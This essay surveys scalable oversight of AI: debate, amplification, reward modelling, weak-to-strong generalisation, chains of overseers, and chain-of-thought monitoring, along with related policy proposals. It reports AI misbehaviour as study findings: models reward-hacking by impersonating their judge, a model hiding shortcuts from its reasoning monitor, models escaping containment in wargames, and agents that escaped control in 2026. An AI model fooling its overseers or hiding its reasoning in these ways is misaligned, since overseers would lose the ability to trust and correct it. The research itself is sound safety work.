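Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other to the bottom on civilian AI. When a country regulates the use of AI badly, most of the resulting accidents happen at home, so its own citizens have a reason to object. They compare AI with nuclear power, which led to no arms race and provoked a backlash in many countries. Their argument is persuasive for AI used in hospitals and payment systems, but less so for AI development, where governments may accept some danger at home to stay ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this possibility.

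In one of three international proposals that appeared in November 2026, Burnham announced that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Oversight needs independent checks because a promise to supervise means little if no outsider can test it. The Compact is still a plan, so it has no agreed standard for what those checks would measure.

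Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", which they can decide for themselves, but accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so in the terms of the game, several of the players with the most to gain from dropping supervision have promised nothing. The shared alerts could still be useful, because regulators need to know about accidents to set sensible penalties for them.

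On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A UN framework could include the United States and China, but each additional government slows agreement and can weaken the text. Nuclear inspections took years to negotiate, and uranium is much easier to detect than inattention in human reviewers.

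Governments can bind the companies that sell to their citizens without waiting for a global agreement, as the European Union has tried to do with Article 14. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If he keeps to that order, British companies will get a domestic rule only after other countries have agreed on the principles.

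## How could weaker judges supervise stronger systems?

A supervisor whom the law requires a firm to keep may still be unable to value a hundred-page financing contract that her AI agent understands better than she does. Scalable oversight is meant to help people judge such work. Most of its methods use AI to break one hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can manage.

### Checking can be easier than doing

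Suppose the building firm's driver has to visit 60 sites, each exactly once, and return to the depot, but many of the sites have no direct road between them. Finding such a route can take a computer a very long time, but checking a proposed one takes a few minutes with a pencil. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of puzzle to support an assumption behind most scalable oversight, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce one. Where that is true, a person can supervise a system that does things she can't do herself.

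The assumption fails for some tasks. If the clerk asks her agent whether to sign the contract and it answers "yes", checking that answer takes as much work as finding it. Leike and his co-authors reply that she can ask for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to write. But an explanation can leave out the clause that matters, so several methods use a second AI system to look for flaws in it.

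### When software checks the proof

Mathematics has the most dependable checkers. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two square matrices with *n* rows, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. By 2024 mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. OpenAI's system proved that the minimum is exactly 9/4, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8.

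Few people could follow 111 pages of new mathematics in a week. A program can check a *formal* proof, however, because it is written in a language precise enough to test whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how OpenAI formalised the new result in Lean, a proof checker. A short file states the theorem and defines what counts as a method for multiplying matrices. It counts each addition, subtraction or multiplication as one operation, and defines the exponent by how fast the number of operations grows as the matrices get larger. A tool called Comparator can then test whether the proof establishes exactly that statement, using only Lean's three standard axioms. The website Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*,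 reports that it rebuilt the proof independently and that two separate checkers accepted it.

People still have to read the short file and judge whether its statement matches what mathematicians meant. Maier read it and found that OpenAI's manuscript covers methods that use division, but the formal version leaves division out. For infinite number systems, this doesn't change the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that methods can work without division. A proof checker such as Lean could not have found the mismatch, because it checks only the statement in the file.

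This is close to the best case for a weak supervisor. She has to check one short file instead of 111 pages, and she doesn't have to substitute a model's opinion for her own. She is less safe without a formal proof. In October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that it had not formalised, after a sign error was discovered. Experts can also check a result by working through it themselves. Outside mathematicians re-proved the faster matrix multiplication method that OpenAI published that month, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for others. This takes much longer than running Lean, but people end up understanding the result.

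Formal checking works only when people can state exactly what they want. The building firm could write a formal rule that no payment may exceed its invoice, but not one for whether a contract is good for the firm.

### Critiques written by AI

For work that has no formal checker, a second AI system can act as a critic. One system does the work, the critic lists faults and where they are, and a person decides which faults are real and whether the work passes. The person then only has to recognise faults instead of finding them. For example, if the critic reports that a clause on page 83 of a contract doubles the interest rate after a single late report, the person can turn to that page and check.

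AI critics are already good at finding faults. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Pooling helped by a similar amount in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), where the best model caught 71.6 percent of planted errors and all the models together caught 83.3 percent. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted information from a paper, which is harder for a critic to point to than a wrong sentence.

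These catch rates may overstate how useful the critics are, because Litvak didn't count false alarms. A critic that objected to every sentence would have caught every false statement but been useless. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues, in which trained critics caught more faults in computer code than unaided people did but also invented some. A person and a critic working together invented fewer faults than the critic alone. The person helped partly by rejecting false complaints, which requires enough skill to recognise them.

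Human and AI reviewers also look for different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports that human reviewers of scientific papers concentrate on broad questions, such as whether the work is new, while AI reviewers raise more technical points. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in the papers' code.

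A critic can help a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers, but it does not help every judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. Further argument between the two sides produced no measurable improvement.

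In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked less once it could repeat the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition plausibly applies to people too. The clerk is still making the decision if she turns to page 83, but the critic is making it for her if she accepts its list without looking. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a weaker model took the place of the human judge.

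### Amplification

A critic helps with finished work. *Amplification*, a method from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, instead helps a person produce answers that are beyond her, so that a system can learn from them. With the financing contract, it would work like this:

1. The clerk receives a question she can't answer alone, such as whether the contract would cost the firm more than its present bank loan.
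2. She divides it into smaller questions, such as how much interest the firm would owe in each year and what it would pay to leave early.
3. Copies of an AI system answer the smaller questions.
4. She combines their answers into one.
5. Developers train the system to give that combined answer directly.
6. She starts again with the improved system, which can now handle harder subquestions.

At first the system answers at random, so the human does all the work and the system learns only what she can do unaided. Each later round extends what it can do a little. If she divides every question into five and training loses nothing, then after ten rounds a single answer reflects 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, small questions. Christiano and his co-authors hope that the final system will approximate a huge team of copies of her.

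The human supervisor's judgement is supposed to supply the goal, because the system learns what a good answer is only from the way she divides questions and combines answers. The 2018 method already delegates most of that judgement to a model. Training requires far more answers than a person could give, so the researchers record some of her decisions, train a model to predict them, and let this predictor divide and combine in her place. In their experiments, the predictor needed tens of thousands of examples, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions.

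No person supplied those examples either. A hand-written program divided the questions, and the system learned five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. It learned them almost as fast as it did from correct answers. This is good evidence that the training process can work, but Christiano and colleagues say it doesn't show whether people can divide real problems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also notes that producing the amplified answers doesn't always have to involve a human.

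Dividing the contract might be harder than it looks. One ordinary clause may count a late report as a default, and another may let the lender seize the firm's cranes after a default. A clerk who asks about each clause separately could get two correct answers and still miss that her firm might lose its cranes over a late report.

### Recursive reward modelling

In *reward modelling*, a common method, one model learns people's preferences and rewards the main system for meeting them. The method requires people who can tell good results from bad. Leike and colleagues proposed applying it *recursively*, so that systems trained on easier tasks help people rate the results of harder ones.

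"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) gives the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Rating each draft would require someone to read the whole book. Developers could first train AI assistants to summarise a plot, check grammar or describe how the characters develop, tasks that people can rate fairly easily. A person could then use the assistants' reports to rate the novels. The system trained on these ratings may later help people evaluate an even harder task.

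Unlike in amplification, the person here divides up the evaluation rather than the question. The system also receives a score for its own attempt instead of an answer to imitate, so it can discover methods that no person would have thought of. But it can also discover ways to raise the score without writing a better book. For example, if nobody assigns an assistant to check for plagiarism, training may reward a novel that copies a famous one.

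Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes build up from one level to the next. If every level preserved 95 percent of the accuracy of the one below and nothing corrected the losses, about 60 percent of the original accuracy would remain after ten levels. Leike and colleagues suggest that assistants trained to look for mistakes might reduce the errors.

The person's ratings still define success, but she bases them on the assistants' reports, and most of the rewards come from the reward model that imitates her. Leike and colleagues write that she does "a smaller and smaller part" of the evaluation as the levels increase. They expect her to leave details to the assistants once she trusts them. She can check whether the grammar assistant is reliable by reading a few pages herself, but she has no similarly easy way to test a report on how 40 characters develop over 900 pages.

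### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this zero-sum game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training the systems to win should teach them to tell the truth.

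In the paper's example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of the arguments for either place, because each debater picks the one that would most damage the other's case.

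A debate about a sum shows how this can save the judge work. Suppose the building firm made 1,024 payments, and Alice gives a total that is $100 too high because she counts payment 700 as $600 instead of $500. The judge has no time to add up all the payments, so the debaters repeatedly halve the set in dispute.

Alice must first give separate totals for payments 1 to 512 and 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that these add up to her overall total. Since that total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half into two quarters, and so on. If she keeps the error in payment 700, the dispute narrows as follows:

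| Split | Payments still in dispute | Number of payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 256 |
| 3 | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 673–704 | 32 |
| 6 | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 699–700 | 2 |
| 10 | 700 | 1 |

The judge now looks up payment 700 in the bank's records and finds $500. She has done ten small additions and checked one record, instead of doing the 1,023 additions needed for the full sum. Alice could have put the false $100 in a different payment, but she had to include it somewhere for her figures to add up to her total. If her total had been right and Bob had accused her anyway, the debate would have ended at a payment she had stated correctly, and Bob would have lost. For about a million payments, the judge would need only ten more splits.

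This works because a sum can be split into subtotals, Bob knows the true ones, and neither debater can alter the bank's records. The question of whether the firm should trust a new supplier doesn't split up in the same way, and the last disputed point might be something the judge can't look up.

### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues compare debate with classes of problems from computer science. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If it answers questions by itself, it can solve the problems in the class P. If someone gives it an answer to check, it can solve those in NP, which includes the driver's route. With two debaters who alternate for a polynomial number of steps, it can solve those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial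 amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

In symbols, Alice wins a question *q* if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, she can open with a statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she can answer with a statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge *H* finds in her favour. One debate follows a single path through the possible exchanges. That path is good evidence about the others because a perfect opponent would have chosen a better one if it existed.

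The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge has a rule suited to the problem and follows it without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption of unlimited computing power by describing debates that an honest side can win with limited computing time.

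Human judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies people questioning a single AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. In the debate about the payments, a judge who makes a mistake in 2 percent of her steps has about an 80 percent chance of completing all 11 correctly. Repeating an addition can catch an arithmetic error, but repetition won't help if she misunderstands what she is checking.

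Irving and colleagues expected that judging every debate would take too much human time, so they proposed training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. People would judge the rest and could test the model by comparing its verdicts with their own on the same debates. After training, a user may see only an answer, without a debate or a judge.

### Debates with human and AI judges

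*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. The 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of the model argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, participants questioned one copy that argued for a single statement, which could be true or false.

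Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement with debate is encouraging because participants changed their minds in the right direction, but guessing would have scored 50 percent. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates, too few to be confident that their final accuracy was above chance.

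Combining judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. In a pooled sample, 75 percent of the most confident judgements were right, compared with 61.3 percent of all judgements. A firm could therefore act on the most confident verdicts and send the others to an expert, but the others would be almost three quarters of the total.

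AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Developers who replace human judges with a cheaper model can't assume debate will help the model as it helps people.

Yet training requires so many verdicts that AI judges would have to give most of them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a weaker model to judge a stronger one's solutions to mathematics problems. When the stronger model had no opponent, it soon learned to fool the judge, a form of *reward hacking*, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a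 critic.

The researchers then added a critic that was rewarded more whenever the judge rejected a solution. The stronger model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without. A version trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap between training without the critic and training on correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the higher peak, because someone who trains a system on questions without known answers can't tell when to stop.

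The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. People chose the rules, the problems and the judging instructions, but gave none of the verdicts. The experiment therefore supports debate more as a way to train systems under AI judges than as a way to keep people in charge.

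### The earlier judge experiments

To test scalable oversight, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it. Most other combinations of people and AI have done worse.

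*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories to create a gap in knowledge between debaters and judges. The debaters, mostly students from a university debate team, could read the story, but the judges could not. Each debate concerned a hard question with two possible answers. The debaters could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies.

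The judges' mistakes give some reason to expect debate to improve with better debaters. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled one might have found. In consultancy, 52 percent of the wrong verdicts arose because the consultant obscured the evidence, and a more skilled consultant would obscure it better. But when GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

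AI debaters soon improved. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, close to the 89 percent that other people scored on such questions after reading the story. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the accuracy of AI judges in debates but lowered it in consultancies.

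| Experiment | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The first entry under "No help" comes from the judges' own estimates before the debates, and the last is the debate group's accuracy before it read any arguments. The table suggests that debate helped much more with the stories, where a well-chosen quotation can settle a question. The judges of the stories could understand the text but didn't have it. Quotations may not help a judge who can't understand the material. For example, a clerk who can't follow a contract may still be confused after two debaters have read her the crucial clause.

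Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this difference in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy in all nine. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but not a judge who could read the text. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

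Consultancy is also easy to beat because these experiments forced the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its side, the judge found its wrong choices just as convincing as its correct ones. A wrong choice was much less likely to convince the judge in a debate. This difference matters because a supervisor's main problem is an adviser that is sincerely mistaken or wants to seem right.

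### Learning more than the teacher knows

The methods described so far try to improve the judge. *Weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the judge as weak as it was and relies on the stronger system to learn what the judge was trying to teach. A violinist can learn from a teacher who plays worse than she does if she knows enough music to recognise what the teacher means. Similarly, a large model may already know a great deal about a subject before anyone teaches it a particular task.

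*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual experiment. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and use it as the weak supervisor. They then train a large model on the small one's answers, including its mistakes. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which shows the best it could have done. The *performance gap recovered* is

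(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 72 and the ceiling model 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60 percent of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor would recover none of the gap, and one that did worse than its supervisor would recover a negative percentage.

Burns and colleagues changed the training of a large model to reinforce its confidence in its own predictions, so that it would disagree with its weaker supervisor more readily. This helps when the model is right, but it would be dangerous if the model had confidently learned the wrong goal, because the same change would train it to disregard corrections.

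Recent results vary with the conditions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students taught with images that differed from those their supervisor had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student ended up worse than its supervisor. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. Theory gives some reason for hope. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a simplified setting in which the supervisor can only guess on the hardest examples, but a student with a more capable design could in principle get them all right.

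In these experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisor. In the intended use, people would label examples as well as they could, and their judgement would affect the outcome only through those labels. The trained system would then answer harder questions without anyone checking whether it had understood what the labellers meant. Developers also couldn't calculate the recovered gap for those questions, because the formula requires a ceiling model trained on correct answers, and nobody would have those answers.

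## Does assisted supervision hold as the gap widens?

Permanent supervision would have to work for the AI systems of 2040 as well as today's, and the later systems may be much further ahead of their human supervisors. A critic that helps the building firm's clerk judge this year's agent could be useless for judging the next agent unless the critic improves too.

### Rating overseers and systems on one scale

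In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or contain the other, the Houdini. Each model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, calculated with the formula used to rate chess players. The researchers then compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

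In these ratings, a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from greater general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden killer | Guard | 13.5% |
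| Debate | A judge must decide which debater is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins, so the Guards show some skill, though they still fail about nine times in ten.

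The researchers forecast these rates by extending straight lines fitted to their results, assuming that the lines never level off. In the backdoor games they ran, even the strongest Houdinis won only slightly more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10 percent figure must depend heavily on extending the lines to stronger systems. The models also acted as adversaries only because they were instructed to, and the backdoors were simpler than real attacks.

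The third column is more encouraging. In three of the four games, greater general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini, so oversight should get easier if both sides improve by the same amount. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more, because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool a Guard.

### Chains of overseers

Developers could also divide a large gap into smaller ones by having a model they trust check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. The success rates above already reflect the best number of steps for each game.

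Whether a chain helps depends on the Guard's *head start*, meaning how far its rating in the game exceeds the Houdini's when both have the same general ability. If both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, a chain of *n* links succeeds with probability

[1 / (1 + 10^((gap/*n* − head start)/400))]^*n*.

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Links | No head start | Head start of 400 | Head start of 800 |
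|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% | 88.2% |

If the Guard has no head start, each extra link makes oversight more likely to fail, because the Guard is the weaker player in every link. A head start makes a few links useful, but a long chain still has too many chances to fail. Developers therefore need a checking task that favours the overseer before they consider chains. They might give the overseer more time, access to the system's records, or the right to repeat a test without warning.

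Failures build up along a chain much as errors can in recursive reward modelling. If ten links each hold 95 percent of the time, independently, the whole chain holds about 60 percent of the time. For the chain to hold 95 percent of the time, each link would have to hold 99.5 percent of the time.

The independence assumption is wrong when links share a cause of failure. If all ten models learned from the same data and have the same blind spot, they may fail together, and the chance that all ten hold could be as high as 95 percent. If failures never coincide, it could be as low as 50 percent. The assumption also fails when one link affects the next, for example when a slightly flawed model trains its successor badly. If the first link holds with probability 0.95 and each later one is a percentage point less reliable, the chain holds 37 percent of the time. But an outside audit at the sixth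 link might find and repair a failure at the third. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could make errors either grow or shrink.

Permanent supervision is harder to achieve than one successful chain, since developers would have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. Suppose each repetition fails with probability *p*, and any failure ends human control for good. Engels and colleagues define the half-life of control as ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*) repetitions. At *p* = 5 percent and two generations a year, the probability that humans still had control would fall to one half in just under seven years.

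A lower constant risk lengthens the half-life but never makes control permanent; for that, the risk has to keep falling. If it began at 5 percent and halved with each generation, the risks would add up to at most 10 percent, so control would have at least a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. Assuming that every failure is final may be too pessimistic, though, since the agents that escaped their developers' control in the summer of 2026 did not end human control of AI.

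### Flaws that neither debater can find

The debate about the building firm's 1,024 payments worked because Bob knew the true subtotals, so he could always say which half contained Alice's error. Sometimes a debater knows that there is an error but not where it is.

A computer can quickly test whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. But if the number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a practical method for finding them on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. Bob runs the quick test and knows that she is wrong. Alice then divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which without finding the factor. If he guesses, Alice splits that range into smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

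This is an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that the problem also arose when people debated physics questions. The dishonest debater could build a long argument in which nearly every step was true, and the honest debater could not find the bad step despite being sure that the conclusion was wrong.

The judge has no good rule for such cases. If she accepts "there is a mistake in there somewhere" as an objection, a dishonest Bob can use it against any long argument, even a correct one. If she rejects it, a dishonest Alice can win with a flawed one. Spot checks don't help much, because a random sample of steps will probably miss a single false one.

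### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

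Alice earns points for correctly identifying the direction of Bob's error, and more points for larger errors. Suppose she splits the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Bob gives each range a 90 percent chance of containing none. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. After another such round, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore earns very little from a flawed argument if she can't locate the flaw herself.

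Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win if her argument meets certain conditions. They also prove that an honest Bob, with effort comparable to Alice's, can keep a dishonest Alice's average score close to zero even if she obfuscates. Three of the paper's current authors had found an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

The most restrictive condition is *stability*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, and a 1 percent chance of error in each step may be enough to make the conclusion unreliable.

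Many of the assurances a supervisor wants are fragile. The claim that nothing in a financing contract could ruin the building firm depends on every clause, so Bob could defeat it by doubting each clause slightly, even if the contract were safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because wrongly rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one. But a firm that kept rejecting good contracts would lose business to less careful rivals, so the method may protect the supervisor's competence while weakening the incentive to supervise.

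The theorem also assumes that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she raises and that the person's final judgement is correct. Bob can use everything Alice can work out, so the result covers two well-matched systems rather than a weak critic facing a much stronger one. His workload may also be large. The proof's upper bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

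The result might also be hard to use in training. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, that is about 0.0002 points, while the last round can be worth almost a whole point. A reward that small could easily disappear in the noise of training. The protocol is a good answer to obfuscation in principle, but nobody knows how many practical questions have stable arguments.

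### Training for approval

A judge who was reliable when developers tested her may become unreliable once they train a system on her verdicts. Training rewards whatever she approves, which is usually correct work but can be work whose faults she misses.

Suppose 10 percent of the invoice agent's payments are wrong. The clerk approves all the correct ones. She catches 80 percent of the wrong ones when the agent gives a full account of its work, but only 30 percent when it gives a short, confident summary. She therefore approves 92 percent of payments with full accounts and 97 percent of those with summaries. If developers trained the agent on her approvals, it would learn to write summaries. Its approval rate would rise, but its payments would be no more accurate, and she would approve seven wrong payments in every hundred instead of two.

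Mitchell and colleagues describe how fatigue could turn this into a feedback loop, even if no developer intends it. A tired reviewer approves plans quickly, and developers treat the approvals as evidence of success. Training then favours fluent summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next reviewer less attentive, so the approvals become even less informative. An agent that can predict where a reviewer is unlikely to look might also learn to put its failures there.

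Mitchell and her co-authors present the loop as a risk and have not measured it. Kenton and colleagues' experiment already showed part of it, when a model without an opponent learned to fool an AI judge while its accuracy fell. A tired person may be easier to fool than that judge, or harder, since people can change what they look for.

Developers can break the loop by comparing approvals with something the reviewer's attention doesn't affect. If the building firm plants false invoices, it can discard the approvals from any session in which the clerk missed them. That protects the training data against her fatigue, but not against errors she couldn't recognise even when fully awake. As the capability gap grows, more of the agent's errors will be of that kind.

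### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. Overseers can then see a plan to cheat before they see its result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended more research and investment in such monitoring but warned that it may be fragile.

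Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example of that fragility in one of the company's small training runs, which was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent during training, while features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer who counted only the mentions would have thought the penalty had worked.

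If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

The run was small, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor would have become less useful but still of some use. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy takes some restraint, because a developer who reads a plan to cheat will want to remove that behaviour, but if she trains the model not to write such plans, she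 may lose her means of finding later ones.

### Can the assistants keep up?

Optimists reply that overseers will improve too, because each generation of AI can help people supervise the next. The capability gap that matters would then be between the system and the best assistant people can trust. That gap might stay small even if the gap between the system and its human overseer became enormous.

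For AI assistance to keep pace, all of the following must be true:

- Assistants get better at finding faults at least as fast as systems get better at hiding them.
- Systems continue to leave evidence that assistants can read.
- Developers keep some checks out of training, so that systems don't learn to satisfy them.
- People have grounds for trusting an assistant that don't depend on the system it is checking.
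- A person can still understand the assistant's report well enough to act on it.

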